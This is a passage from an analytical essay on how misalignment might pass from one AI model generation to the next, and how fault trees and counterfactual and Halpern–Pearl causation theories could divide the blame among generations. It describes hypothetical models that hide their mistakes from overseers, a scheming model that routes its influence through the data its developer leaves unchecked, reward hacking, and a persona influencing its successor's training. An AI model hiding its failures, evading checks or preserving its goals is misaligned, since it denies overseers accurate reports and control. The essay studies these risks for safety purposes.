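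In an informal experiment posted on an internet forum, a persona helped to shape another model. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o until it readily adopted an "awakened" persona, a character that talks about its own existence and continuity. They asked the persona what a successor should preserve and, with help from another AI model, turned its answers into 50 training conversations. An ordinary GPT-4o trained on these conversations preferred the awakened identity to six alternatives, even without a prompt. Its preference score rose from −1.08 to +1.38, where zero means no preference.

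The same conversations had much less effect on Llama, a model with a different architecture, whose score rose from 0.25 to 0.42. When the experimenters gave Llama a prompt describing the persona, the original persona could not tell Llama's answers from its own. An ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt also fooled it, so this result is little evidence that the training worked. People chose the persona, supplied the tools and ran the training. The experiment therefore shows that a character can influence its own reproduction when people help it, not that a model can preserve hidden goals against its developers' wishes.

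If deliberate preservation happens, its rate probably won't be constant across generations. A model must understand training well enough to influence its successor in a chosen direction, so B may be better at it than A. Subliminal transfer doesn't require this skill. An analyst who uses one rate for every generation assumes that this difference doesn't matter.

### How training and testing change the odds

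Consistency training is a form of post-training that uses a model's own answers to teach it to respond similarly across related inputs or repeated attempts. For example, the model may generate several answers to a question, select the one it rates most probable, and then be trained on that answer. This saves people from writing the correct answers, but it can also reinforce a consistent fault.

Africa and Mani tested seven such methods on 108 models deliberately misaligned by fine-tuning. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning. The two most effective methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But all seven usually made sycophancy worse, and reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs. A company could therefore reduce one inherited fault and strengthen another with the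 same procedure.

Selection explains part of this. A method that always picks the highest-scoring answer will train the model on more misaligned answers if those tend to score higher, and will filter them out if they tend to score lower. In the experiments, however, much of the improvement came from fine-tuning a model on its own answers, even with no selection. Africa and Mani suggest that faults which appear only under certain conditions tend to disappear, while stable ones survive. A's habit of hiding mistakes might survive or disappear, depending on how reliably it appears when honesty would halt a task.

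Testing can affect the line in a similar way, because a company normally builds on models that pass its tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled this as natural selection. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", each with a real value to the world and an effect on the model's test score. Models with higher scores were more likely to have descendants. When a tenth of the initial beliefs came from a cluster that did well on tests but was harmful, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population.

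Eicher simulated these beliefs as numbers and trained no real models, so we can't use the 32% to estimate how common deception will be in AI systems. The mechanism is still relevant. If B passes its tests because they can't detect its kind of fault, and the company uses the same tests on C, the tests will probably miss the fault again. Multiplying the chances of a miss at each generation, as if they were independent, could then seriously underestimate the chance that the fault reaches C.

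### From experiments to a transmission probability

Most of these results report how often a successor displays a trait, and none gives the probability that misalignment will pass from one frontier model to the next. Cloud and colleagues found that almost 10% of a student's answers were misaligned, but this does not mean that transmission had a 10% chance. The student may have acquired a disposition that appears in about one answer in ten. If the company's definition of a misaligned model includes such a student, transmission succeeded, and a probability based on the share of answers would be far too low.

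The experiments also begin with faults that researchers implanted, which are often strong. In frontier development, the fault may be weaker, the training data comes from many sources, and the company tries to correct bad behaviour before release. These differences probably reduce transmission. But the subliminal experiments examine only training data, one of several ways an older model can shape its successor.

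The results do justify rejecting the claim that filtering the data reduces the probability of transmission to zero. They also support a higher estimate when a company keeps training the same parameters on preferences that favour the latest model, and a lower one when it pre-trains a new base model and draws little of its data from the old model. An estimate for the second link should also take into account what happened at the first, because the owl preference faded much more slowly after the initial step.

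A developer could measure part of the probability directly by implanting a harmless trait in one model, running its normal training process many times at a small scale, and counting the successors that have the trait and pass the developer's tests. The developer still wouldn't know whether real misalignment spreads as easily as the implanted trait, or whether the largest models behave like the small ones.

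Until somebody has such measurements, 0.5 for each step is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If A has a fault, that rate gives it a 25% chance of reaching C through B, compared with 1% at a rate of 0.1 and 81% at 0.9. The experiments cannot rule out either 0.1 or 0.9 for every kind of fault and every way of building a successor, so an analyst should repeat any attribution across a wide range of rates.

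## Drawing the fault tree for three generations

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst needs the transmission rate from each generation to the next, the chance that each generation develops a fault of its own, the chance that people fail to stop C, and a way to combine them. Engineers often use a fault tree for this, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

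Fault trees come from American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), analysts of the Minuteman missile covered the whole weapon with three trees, one for each kind of accident they most wanted to avoid. Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so low that it discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up the approach after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Two years later, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) turned a course that the US nuclear regulator had run since 1975 into a manual that many other industries adopted.

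### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst works backward from it one step at a time, looking only for the immediate causes of each event. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The cause may be a burst main several streets away, but an analyst who jumps straight to that could miss a closed valve in between. The analyst stops at basic events, which are not broken down further, usually because data are available at that level.

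Gates join the events. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. The event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. A spacecraft with two fuel cells and a battery loses power only if all three fail, so an AND gate joins those failures. If two events are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the gates work like this:

- AND: *p* × *q*
- OR: 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which equals *p* + *q* − *pq*

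Stamatelatos and colleagues also draw a distinction that helps with attribution. Events below an AND gate jointly cause the event above it, whereas events below an OR gate are more specific versions of it. For example, a valve that somebody closed by mistake is one kind of closed valve. Similarly, "B inherited A's fault" is one way for B to be misaligned, and its causes, A's fault and the transmission of that fault, are further down the tree.

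A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. Together, the minimal cut sets cover every way the tree allows the top event to happen. A minimal cut set with only one event is a warning to the designer, because that event alone could bring down the system.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. An event tree for the story would start when A begins to hide its mistakes. Some branches would end in catastrophe, and others would end harmlessly because B never picked up the habit or because people stopped C. This is useful to a developer who has just found a fault in A and wants to know what might follow. Attribution starts from the catastrophe and works back to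 its possible causes, so a fault tree is the better starting point for it.

### The tree for A, B and C

The top event in this tree is a catastrophe caused by a misaligned C. Choosing the top event means choosing the moment at which to locate the risk. An analyst who cares about the point of no return would put that at the top instead, and might need different events below it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, which makes everything beneath it wrong too.

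The probabilities below are round numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They are not estimates for any real company or model.

- **Catastrophe** (AND)
  - People fail to stop a misaligned C: 0.5
  - **C is misaligned** (OR)
    - C develops fresh misalignment: 0.1
    - **C inherits misalignment from B** (AND)
      - Transmission from B to C: 0.5
      - **B is misaligned** (OR)
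        - B develops fresh misalignment: 0.1
        - **B inherits misalignment from A** (AND)
          - Transmission from A to B: 0.5
          - A develops fresh misalignment: 0.4

The tree has six basic events. Fresh misalignment counts whether or not anyone notices it. The chance of catching it is included in the next step, as part of either transmission or the failure to stop C. A is the first generation, so all of its misalignment is fresh. The tree treats the six events as independent, which would be wrong if, for example, one flawed test let faults through at both links.

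The calculation starts at the bottom and works up:

1. B inherits A's misalignment with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
2. B is misaligned with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28.
3. C inherits B's misalignment with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.
4. C is misaligned with probability 1 − (0.86 × 0.9) = 0.226.
5. The catastrophe happens with probability 0.226 × 0.5 = 0.113, or 11.3%.

B and C can each inherit misalignment or develop it afresh, yet both are less likely to be misaligned than A. A misaligned generation passes on its misalignment only half the time, and the 10% chance of fresh misalignment does not make up for this. If *m* is the probability that one generation is misaligned, the probability for the next is 0.1 + 0.45*m*. With the same numbers, the probability in a longer line would settle at about 18%, whether A started at 0.4 or 0.9. A's influence shrinks by more than half at every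 step, so its share of the risk depends heavily on how many generations separate it from the harm.

### Why the cut sets add up to too much

The tree has three minimal cut sets, one for each generation in which the fault could begin.

| Where the fault begins | Events in the cut set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fresh misalignment in A, transmission to B, transmission to C, failure to stop C | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% |
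| B | Fresh misalignment in B, transmission to C, failure to stop C | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% |
| C | Fresh misalignment in C, failure to stop C | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| Sum | | 12.5% |

The sum is higher than the 11.3% from the step-by-step calculation because more than one cut set can be complete in the same history. For example, C might inherit a fault that began in A and also develop one of its own. Adding the cut sets' probabilities counts that one catastrophe twice.

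In 10,000 histories that follow these probabilities exactly, A's cut set is complete in 500, B's in 250 and C's in 500, for a total of 1,250. This total counts 110 histories twice because two sets are complete in them, and another 5 three times because all three are. Subtracting the 120 extra counts leaves 1,130 catastrophes. In 1,015 of them only one cut set is complete, so the fault can be traced to a single generation. In the other 115, removing one generation's fault would not have prevented the catastrophe, so any account of causation needs a rule for attributing them.

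Engineers often add the probabilities of cut sets anyway, because the overlap is tiny when the events are rare. If fresh misalignment were ten times less likely in every generation, the sum would be 1.25% and the correct answer 1.24%. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method once the sum passes 10%, as it does in the example. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often involve probabilities of this size, so an analyst who adds cut sets should check that the sum is still accurate enough.

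One exact method uses a binary decision diagram, which sorts the histories into paths that cannot overlap. The total is correct, but the size of each path depends on which event the analyst considers first. Starting with C's fresh misalignment gives C 5%, B 2.25% and A 4.05%. Starting with A's gives A 5%, B 2% and C 4.3%. Both add up to 11.3%. These figures look like shares of the risk, but A's changes by almost a percentage point only because the order of the calculation changed. The tree shows how large the risk is and how it could arise, but the analyst still needs a rule for dividing it among the generations.

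### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees, which lay out the sequences that could follow an initiating event, with fault trees, which give the probability of each system failure along the way. An assessment of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the method does not carry over directly. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the figures. A neural network has no parts of this kind, and it may also fail in ways that nobody put on the diagram. They write that, for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

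The lack of separable parts matters less for the tree above, because its events concern whole models rather than their internals. But it also means there are no failure rates to look up, so someone has to estimate them. The possibility of new ways to fail is more serious. A misaligned B that tried to preserve its goals might influence C in a way missing from the tree, and then 11.3% would be too low.

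Wisakanto and colleagues propose a framework that starts with a model's capabilities, its knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). The assessor then traces risk pathways, the causal chains that lead from one of these to harm in society, working along them in both directions. There is too little history to support precise numbers, so the assessor gives each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, both on the scale of orders of magnitude. The assessor must also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice so that others can challenge them.

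*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports the formula that they suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

This is a single AND gate. An analyst could adapt it to C by replacing misuse with misalignment, but C's 22.6% chance of misalignment would be an input, with no record of how much came from A. The bands are also too coarse to compare generations. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, all three cut sets would fall into it, although A's is twice as likely as B's. Bands can help a regulator decide whether a risk is tolerable, but they help a developer much less in deciding which generation to examine first.

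*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, takes a more numerical approach. It criticises the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues for producing a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios, and instead selects a few representative ones and breaks each into steps. Experts then estimate each step using a modified Delphi process, in which they typically make their own estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They give a most likely value and a confidence interval. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each step from the experts' range, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible risks rather than a single figure.

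Few people are expert in both AI and a particular kind of harm, so the SaferAI team also explores using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Using them is awkward for a tree about inherited misalignment, because the estimator might belong to the same line of models whose soundness is in question. The team has tested its method mostly on cyberattacks, but intends it to cover loss of control too.

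Simulation can also show the effect of shared uncertainty, which single figures hide. An analyst who is unsure about transmission from A to B is probably unsure about B to C for the same reasons. When several events rely on the same data, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise drawing one value for all of them in each run of the simulation. Suppose the transmission rate is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, which averages 0.5. If the simulation draws a separate rate for each link, A's cut set still averages 5%. If it draws one rate for both, the average rises by about a fifth, to about 6.1%, even though the best guess for each link is still 0.5. This happens because A's fault has to pass through both links, so the shared rate is squared, and high rates then raise the average more than low rates reduce it. The cut sets for B and C do not change.

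Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, argue for this kind of care in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that building scenarios and estimating their probabilities should be done together, because the links between steps show which probabilities depend on one another. They think published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook those dependencies. One tool they recommend is the Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event changes with the others.

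They also want developers to keep updating their risk models as test results and incidents come in. In the example, learning that B is misaligned would raise the risk of catastrophe from 11.3% to 27.5% if nothing else changed. But a company that knew about B's fault would probably act on it, for example by looking for the same fault in C or training C without B's help, and the transmission rate would fall. Changing only the figure for B would therefore overstate the danger.

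### What a static tree leaves out

An AND gate in an ordinary fault tree requires all its events to happen but ignores their order. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a machine with a spare unit and a switch that brings the spare into use. If the switch breaks before the main unit does, the machine stops when the main unit fails, but if the switch breaks afterwards, the machine keeps running because the spare is already in use.

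People's chance of stopping C also depends on the order of events. They have to discover its fault before the point of no return, and the tree represents this with a single probability of 0.5. If discovery comes at a constant rate *d* per month and the point of no return at a constant rate *r*, the chance that the point of no return comes first is *r* / (*r* + *d*), the handbook's formula for the switch. Equal rates give 0.5. If the company doubled its rate of discovery, the chance would fall to a third and the risk of catastrophe to 7.5%. Constant rates are a crude assumption, though, because *r* would probably rise as the company gave C more to do.

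Some engineers use dynamic fault trees, which have special gates for the order of events. Software turns the tree into a model of all the states the system can pass through, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components.

Engineers who want a separate probability for each phase of a mission can also divide an ordinary tree by time, assigning each cut set to the phase in which its last event happens. This rule would put the whole 11.3% in C's phase, since every cut set ends with the failure to stop C. The rule is a sensible way to date the catastrophe, but it would attribute none of it to A, even though A's cut set is as likely as C's, at 5% each. An analyst should therefore not read a phase-by-phase risk profile as showing where the causes lie.

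Feedback is harder to draw because a tree can't contain a loop, which would make an event one of its own causes. The tree for A, B and C avoids loops by treating each generation as a separate model, which works as long as earlier generations influence later ones and not the reverse. It would fail if the company used B to update A and then used A's output to train C. It would also be hard to use for daily retraining like Agent-2's in the scenario *AI 2027*, because the analyst would need hundreds of almost identical generations.

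When two systems affect each other, analysts usually break the loop by drawing a separate tree for each one and counting only the faults that start inside the other. This omits any effect that builds up over repeated passes through the loop. Roe and colleagues found that some traits grew stronger over repeated cycles of preference training, and a tree with the loop removed would not show that growth.

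Finally, every event in a fault tree either happens or does not, so B counts as misaligned whether it has one fault or two. Counting the faults separately would make little difference. If an inherited fault and a fresh one each had a separate 50% chance of reaching C, the risk would be 11.5% instead of 11.3%. Severity matters more. A slight habit of hiding errors and a settled plan to deceive the company both count as misalignment, but the plan might be much harder to detect and stop. An analyst could give each its own branch, with its own rates of transmission and discovery, but would then have to guess many of the numbers twice. Stamatelatos and colleagues quote a maxim among fault tree analysts that applies here: "too much detail, too much uncertainty".

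## The counterfactual test and where it fails

The simplest way to decide whether a generation's fault caused a catastrophe is to ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without the fault. If it would not have, the fault is a cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well in the story of A, B and C. If A had not had a habit of hiding mistakes, B and C would not have picked it up, and C would have reported the failure while people could still repair it. The test fails when more than one fault was enough on its own to cause the catastrophe, as happens in about a tenth of the catastrophes in the worked example.

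### Lewis and counterfactual dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits David Hume with the first explicit counterfactual definition of causation, in 1748, though he did not develop it. The modern theory comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 defined causal dependence between events. If events *c* and *e* both happened, *e* depends on *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*.

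Lewis evaluated claims about what would have occurred by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. "Without *c*, *e* would not have occurred" is true if some world that lacks both events is more like the actual world than any world that lacks *c* but still contains *e*. The most similar worlds without *c* usually share the actual past until just before *c* and then depart from it in one small respect.

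An analyst who imagines B without its fault should therefore leave A as it was. Discovering that B is sound, unlike imagining it repaired, gives evidence about A. In the worked example, that discovery would lower the probability that A is misaligned from 40% to 25%, since a misaligned A passes on its fault half the time.

In Lewis's later version, which allows for chance, *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. The encyclopedia's example is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Someone who turns up a dial that makes the explosion more likely has helped cause it, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. This version suits the worked example because every step from A to C is also a matter of chance. The chance of catastrophe is 17.4% if A is misaligned and 7.25% if A is sound. It is 27.5% with fresh misalignment in B and 9.5% without it, and 50% with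 fresh misalignment in C and 7% without it. The definition leaves open how big a difference has to be to count as "much".

### Removing one fault at a time

In a forecast, the analyst doesn't know which faults will occur, so the natural way to apply the test is to set the probability of one fault to zero, recalculate the tree and see how far the risk falls. This uses a well-aligned version of each model as the baseline.

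Suppose A is certain to be sound. B can then be misaligned only through its own training, with probability 0.1, so C inherits misalignment with probability 0.05. C is misaligned with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 0.145, and halving that gives a risk of 7.25%.

| Fresh misalignment removed | Remaining risk | Fall in percentage points | Share of the 11.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.25% | 4.05 | 35.8% |
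| B | 9.5% | 1.8 | 15.9% |
| C | 7% | 4.3 | 38.1% |
| Sum | | 10.15 | 89.8% |

A's fault is much less dangerous than C's once it has formed, but it is four times as likely to form, so the two stages have similar shares. C's share is slightly larger because inherited faults make C's own fault redundant less often than faults that arise in B or C make A's redundant.

The shares leave out 10.2% of the risk. Of the 1,130 catastrophes in 10,000 histories, only A's fault was enough to cause 405, only B's was enough for 180, and only C's was enough for 430. In the other 115, more than one fault was enough, so removing a single fault would not have prevented them, and none of the three falls in risk includes them. The faults present in C were A's and B's in 45 of these, A's and C's in another 45, B's and C's in 20, and all three in 5.

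A harm is overdetermined when two or more causes are each enough to produce it alone. Lewis thought symmetrical cases of overdetermination were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear intuitions about them. Someone dividing a forecast can't set these cases aside so easily, and they become more common as faults become more common. If B and C were each as likely as A to develop fresh misalignment, the missing share would be 23%.

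### Counting the other events in the tree

The analyst can also separately remove the tree's two transmissions and the failure to stop C. Preventing transmission from A to B lowers the risk by 4.05 points, the same as removing A's fault, because A's fault has no other route to C. Preventing transmission from B to C lowers it by 6.3 points. If people always stopped a misaligned C, the whole 11.3 points would disappear. The six reductions add up to 31.8 points, or 281% of the risk.

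Each figure is correct, but the total is too high because a catastrophe usually needs several things to happen together, and the test counts it once for each. When A's fault is the only one, there are four but-for causes: the fault, the two transmissions and the failure to stop C. When B's is the only one there are three, and when C's is the only one there are two. In the 45 overdetermined catastrophes that involve only A's and B's faults, the transmission from B to C and the failure to stop C both pass the test. In the other 70, only the failure to stop C does. The average is 2.81 but-for causes per catastrophe, which gives the 281%.

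The test therefore undercounts risk when any one of several causes would have been enough, and counts the same risk more than once when several causes were all needed. Shares that add up to about 100% could still be wrong, because the two errors can cancel out in the total.

### A fault held in reserve

In preemption, one cause produces the harm before another can. This is a harder problem than overdetermination because most people have a firm view about which cause was responsible.

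Suppose C inherits A's habit of hiding failures by way of B. During C's training, the company checks whether C keeps halting its tasks to report failures. If it does, the company plans to reward it for finishing without interruption, which would teach it to hide failures. C already hides them, so it never halts, and the company never adds the reward. C later causes the catastrophe.

If A had been sound, C would have halted its tasks, the company would have added the reward, and C would have learned the habit anyway. A's fault therefore fails the but-for test. The company's plan to add the reward also fails, because C would have inherited the habit without it. Yet the harmful habit came from A, and the company never carried out its plan.

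The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with two assassins. One shoots and kills a dictator. The other, who would have fired if necessary, sees the first pull the trigger and holds back. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's action, because the second would have killed the dictator anyway. Lewis answered by defining a cause as an event linked to the effect by a chain of dependence, whether or not the effect depends on it directly. Here the bullet in flight depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already held back.

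The same approach works for C. Just after the company decides against the reward, C's inherited habit depends on A's fault. The catastrophe depends on that habit, because without it C would have reported the failure, and the reward can no longer teach C not to report it. A's fault is therefore a cause of the catastrophe, while no such chain links the company's plan to the catastrophe.

The fault tree doesn't show whether C's own fault can form alongside an inherited one or forms only when C has inherited nothing. It gives C a 10% chance of developing its own fault, and the total risk is 11.3% in both cases. Investigators would need training records to tell which happened.

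### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more precise approach. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that determine the value of each variable from the others. They then change one variable by hand and see what follows. The preemption case needs five variables, each of which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

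- *a*: A develops its fault.
- *g*: the company is prepared to add the reward.
- *h*: C inherits the habit. In this history the fault passes down the line, so *h* = *a*.
- *s*: the company adds the reward, and C learns the habit from it. This is 1 if *g* = 1 and *h* = 0.
- *y*: the catastrophe happens. This is 1 if *h* = 1 or *s* = 1.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the version used here. Let *M* be the equations, *u* the background circumstances and *φ* the outcome. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in a given situation, ← means setting a variable by hand, and ¬ means "not". A set of variables *X* with actual values *x* is an actual cause of *φ* if it meets three conditions:

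- **AC1:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *φ*. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*, for some other values *x′* and some set *W* of other variables, which keep their actual values *w*. The outcome would not have happened if *X* had been different and the variables in *W* had stayed as they were.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions. This stops a cause from including irrelevant extras.

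If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC2 improves on that test by letting us hold other facts fixed. Here the useful fact to hold fixed is that the company never added the reward, so *s* = 0.

| Situation | *a* | *g* | *h* | *s* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A is sound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is sound, with *s* frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
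| The company has no such plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing A's fault while *s* is frozen prevents the catastrophe, so A's fault is a cause. The company's plan is not a cause, because removing it never prevents the catastrophe, whichever other variables the analyst freezes.

Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also let the analyst give *W* values it never had. Halpern recounts a case that exposed a flaw in the 2001 version. A prisoner will die if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third loads and fires his own. The first loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third kills the prisoner. The 2001 version counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of death, because the analyst can suppose that the second person fired and the third didn't. The case has the same structure when A's fault disappears in B, and C causes harm through a fault of its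 own. The 2001 version would count A's fault as a cause of the harm even though it never reached C, but the 2005 and 2015 versions would not.

The 2015 version treats overdetermination differently from its predecessors. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest, and either would have been enough. He counts the two together as one cause, and each as only part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a separate cause. Likewise, an inherited fault and a fresh fault in C are parts of one cause when either would have been enough.

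But this depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started (lightning only, match only or both) makes the lightning and the match each a full cause. He considers this a strength, since an analyst who includes those variables cares how the fire started. As a result, two investigators who agree on all the facts about C could still disagree about whether A's fault was a cause or part of one.

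### The NESS test and degrees of responsibility

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed another repair, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), in work that began in 1985. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the NESS test with the structural definition.

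The NESS test fits the fault tree because a minimal cut set is a sufficient set in which every event is necessary. A's fault is a NESS cause of any catastrophe in which A's whole cut set occurred, whatever else went wrong. Of the 1,130 catastrophes, A's fault is a NESS cause of 500, B's of 250 and C's of 500.

In the preemption case, the result depends on what counts as sufficient. The company's plan guaranteed that C would end up with the habit, so the plan counts as a cause on a loose reading. A stricter reading requires every step to have happened. The plan would have worked only if C had halted its tasks and the company had added the reward, and neither happened. On this reading A's fault is a cause and the plan is not, which agrees with Halpern and Pearl.

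All these tests sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for a non-cause and 1/(*k* + 1) for a cause, where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

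In the preemption case the company's plan scores 0, and A's fault scores either 1 or 1/2. With *s* frozen at its actual value, the catastrophe depends on A's fault with no other changes, so *k* = 0 and the score is 1. But this requires imagining that C halts its tasks and the company doesn't add the reward, even though it planned to. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem and let the analyst rule out unreasonable situations. An analyst who rules this one out has to change the company's plan instead, which makes *k* = 1 and the score 1/2. Most people would probably find a score of 1 more natural if the company's plan was uncertain, and 1/2 if it was a fixed procedure.

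To apply the measure to the forecast, the analyst can average each fault's degree of responsibility over all the catastrophes, counting 0 where the fault was not a cause. The analyst should use the 2005 restriction on causes, so that a fault that never reached C scores 0. The table compares the results with the but-for and NESS figures.

| Fresh misalignment in | But-for share | Share of catastrophes in which it is a NESS cause | Average degree of responsibility |
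|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.8% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| B | 15.9% | 22.1% | 19.0% |
| C | 38.1% | 44.2% | 41.2% |
| Sum | 89.8% | 110.6% | 100.1% |

When more than one fault was enough on its own to cause a catastrophe, the but-for test attributes it to none of them, and the NESS test attributes it in full to each. Degrees of responsibility add up to very nearly 100%, because two faults that are each enough usually get half each. When all three faults reach or form in generation C, the faults from A and B get a third each but C's gets a half, because blocking the single transmission from B to C disables the faults from both A and B.

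The degrees need not add up to 100%. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and causes that are jointly needed each get a degree of 1. If the analyst includes all six events in the tree, the average degrees add up to 299%, which is even further from 100% than the but-for test's 281%. The measure corrects the undercounting of alternative causes, but not the repeated counting of causes that work together. A method whose shares always add up to the total, such as the Shapley value, has to start from a different rule.

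Some evidence suggests that people think about responsibility in this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did. This is a reason to use the measure when explaining a decision to the public, but it doesn't show that the measure is the right basis for a safety budget.

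### When later agents react to earlier ones

In the examples so far, the analyst can fairly easily hold one event fixed while changing another. This is harder when the participants respond to one another. A company chooses its tests after seeing how a model behaves, and a scheming model might choose what to do after seeing the tests.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They model several agents who act over a series of steps, each with only partial information. They translate this model into structural equations and find cases that both the but-for test and the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition handle badly.

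An assassin poisons a victim's water and would have done so later if it hadn't already been poisoned. Saving the victim requires preventing both poisonings, so the but-for test makes the cause a pair of actions, poisoning the water first and not poisoning it later, which is absurd. The Halpern–Pearl definition holds the later action fixed as it actually occurred, so the first poisoning alone counts as the cause. The preemption case with C has the same structure, with the company's decision not to add the reward in place of the second action.

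The definition does worse in a case where a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine, and an assassin sees which one he chooses and poisons the other. Suppose the bodyguard chooses the water. The Halpern–Pearl definition makes his choice a cause of death, because the analyst can keep the poison in the wine and imagine the antidote there too. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so his choice made no difference.

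Something similar could happen between two model generations. Suppose a company has time to check either the code or the data that B produces for C. It checks the code, and B, which is scheming and knows this, hides its influence in the data. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, the choice to check the code is a cause of C's misalignment. But if the company had checked the data, B would have used the code instead.

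Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that starts with a but-for cause, meaning a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the imagined history, and otherwise it is only a background condition. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the cause in the assassin's case, and the bodyguard is not a cause of the death. B's decision to use the data is a cause of C's misalignment, but the company's choice of what to check is not.

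The answer depends on which options the analyst includes. If the company could have checked both the code and the data, its decision to check only one passes even the but-for test. Investigators who accepted the company's description of its options could therefore miss its most important mistake.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the measure of responsibility. They start from a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure in which an agent's degree of responsibility is *m*/*k*, where *m* is the number of its actions in the cause and *k* is the total number of actions in the cause and the background conditions. (This *k* counts all the actions, unlike the one in 1/(*k* + 1).) The assassin who planned a second attempt gets 1/2, while one who planned a single attempt gets 1, so an agent can reduce its responsibility by planning to do the same harm again. Their measure prevents this by leaving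 an agent's own background actions out of *k*, so both assassins get 1.

This matters when the same company trained both A and C. If the company would have taught C the habit anyway, it bears half the responsibility for A's fault under the older measure and all of it under the revised one. If another company trained A, that company bears half under either measure, because someone else made the reserve mistake.

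Researchers compared the Halpern–Pearl definition and the but-for test with their own definition of causation, using a card game in which two teammates play to beat another pair. In most games where the teammates made 12 moves in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two moves as parts of causes, judged by the researchers' definition, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility, with the largest change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the measure.

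Their method needs more information than investigators of an AI catastrophe would have. It requires them to know every chance event and the rule each agent followed, and it searches through every possible alternative. When events are partly random, causal models that fit the same probabilities can also imply different outcomes for a particular case. This is a serious problem for AI training, where changing only the random seed can change the result, as it did in the reruns by Roe and colleagues, so nobody could say with confidence what B would have been like if A had been sound.

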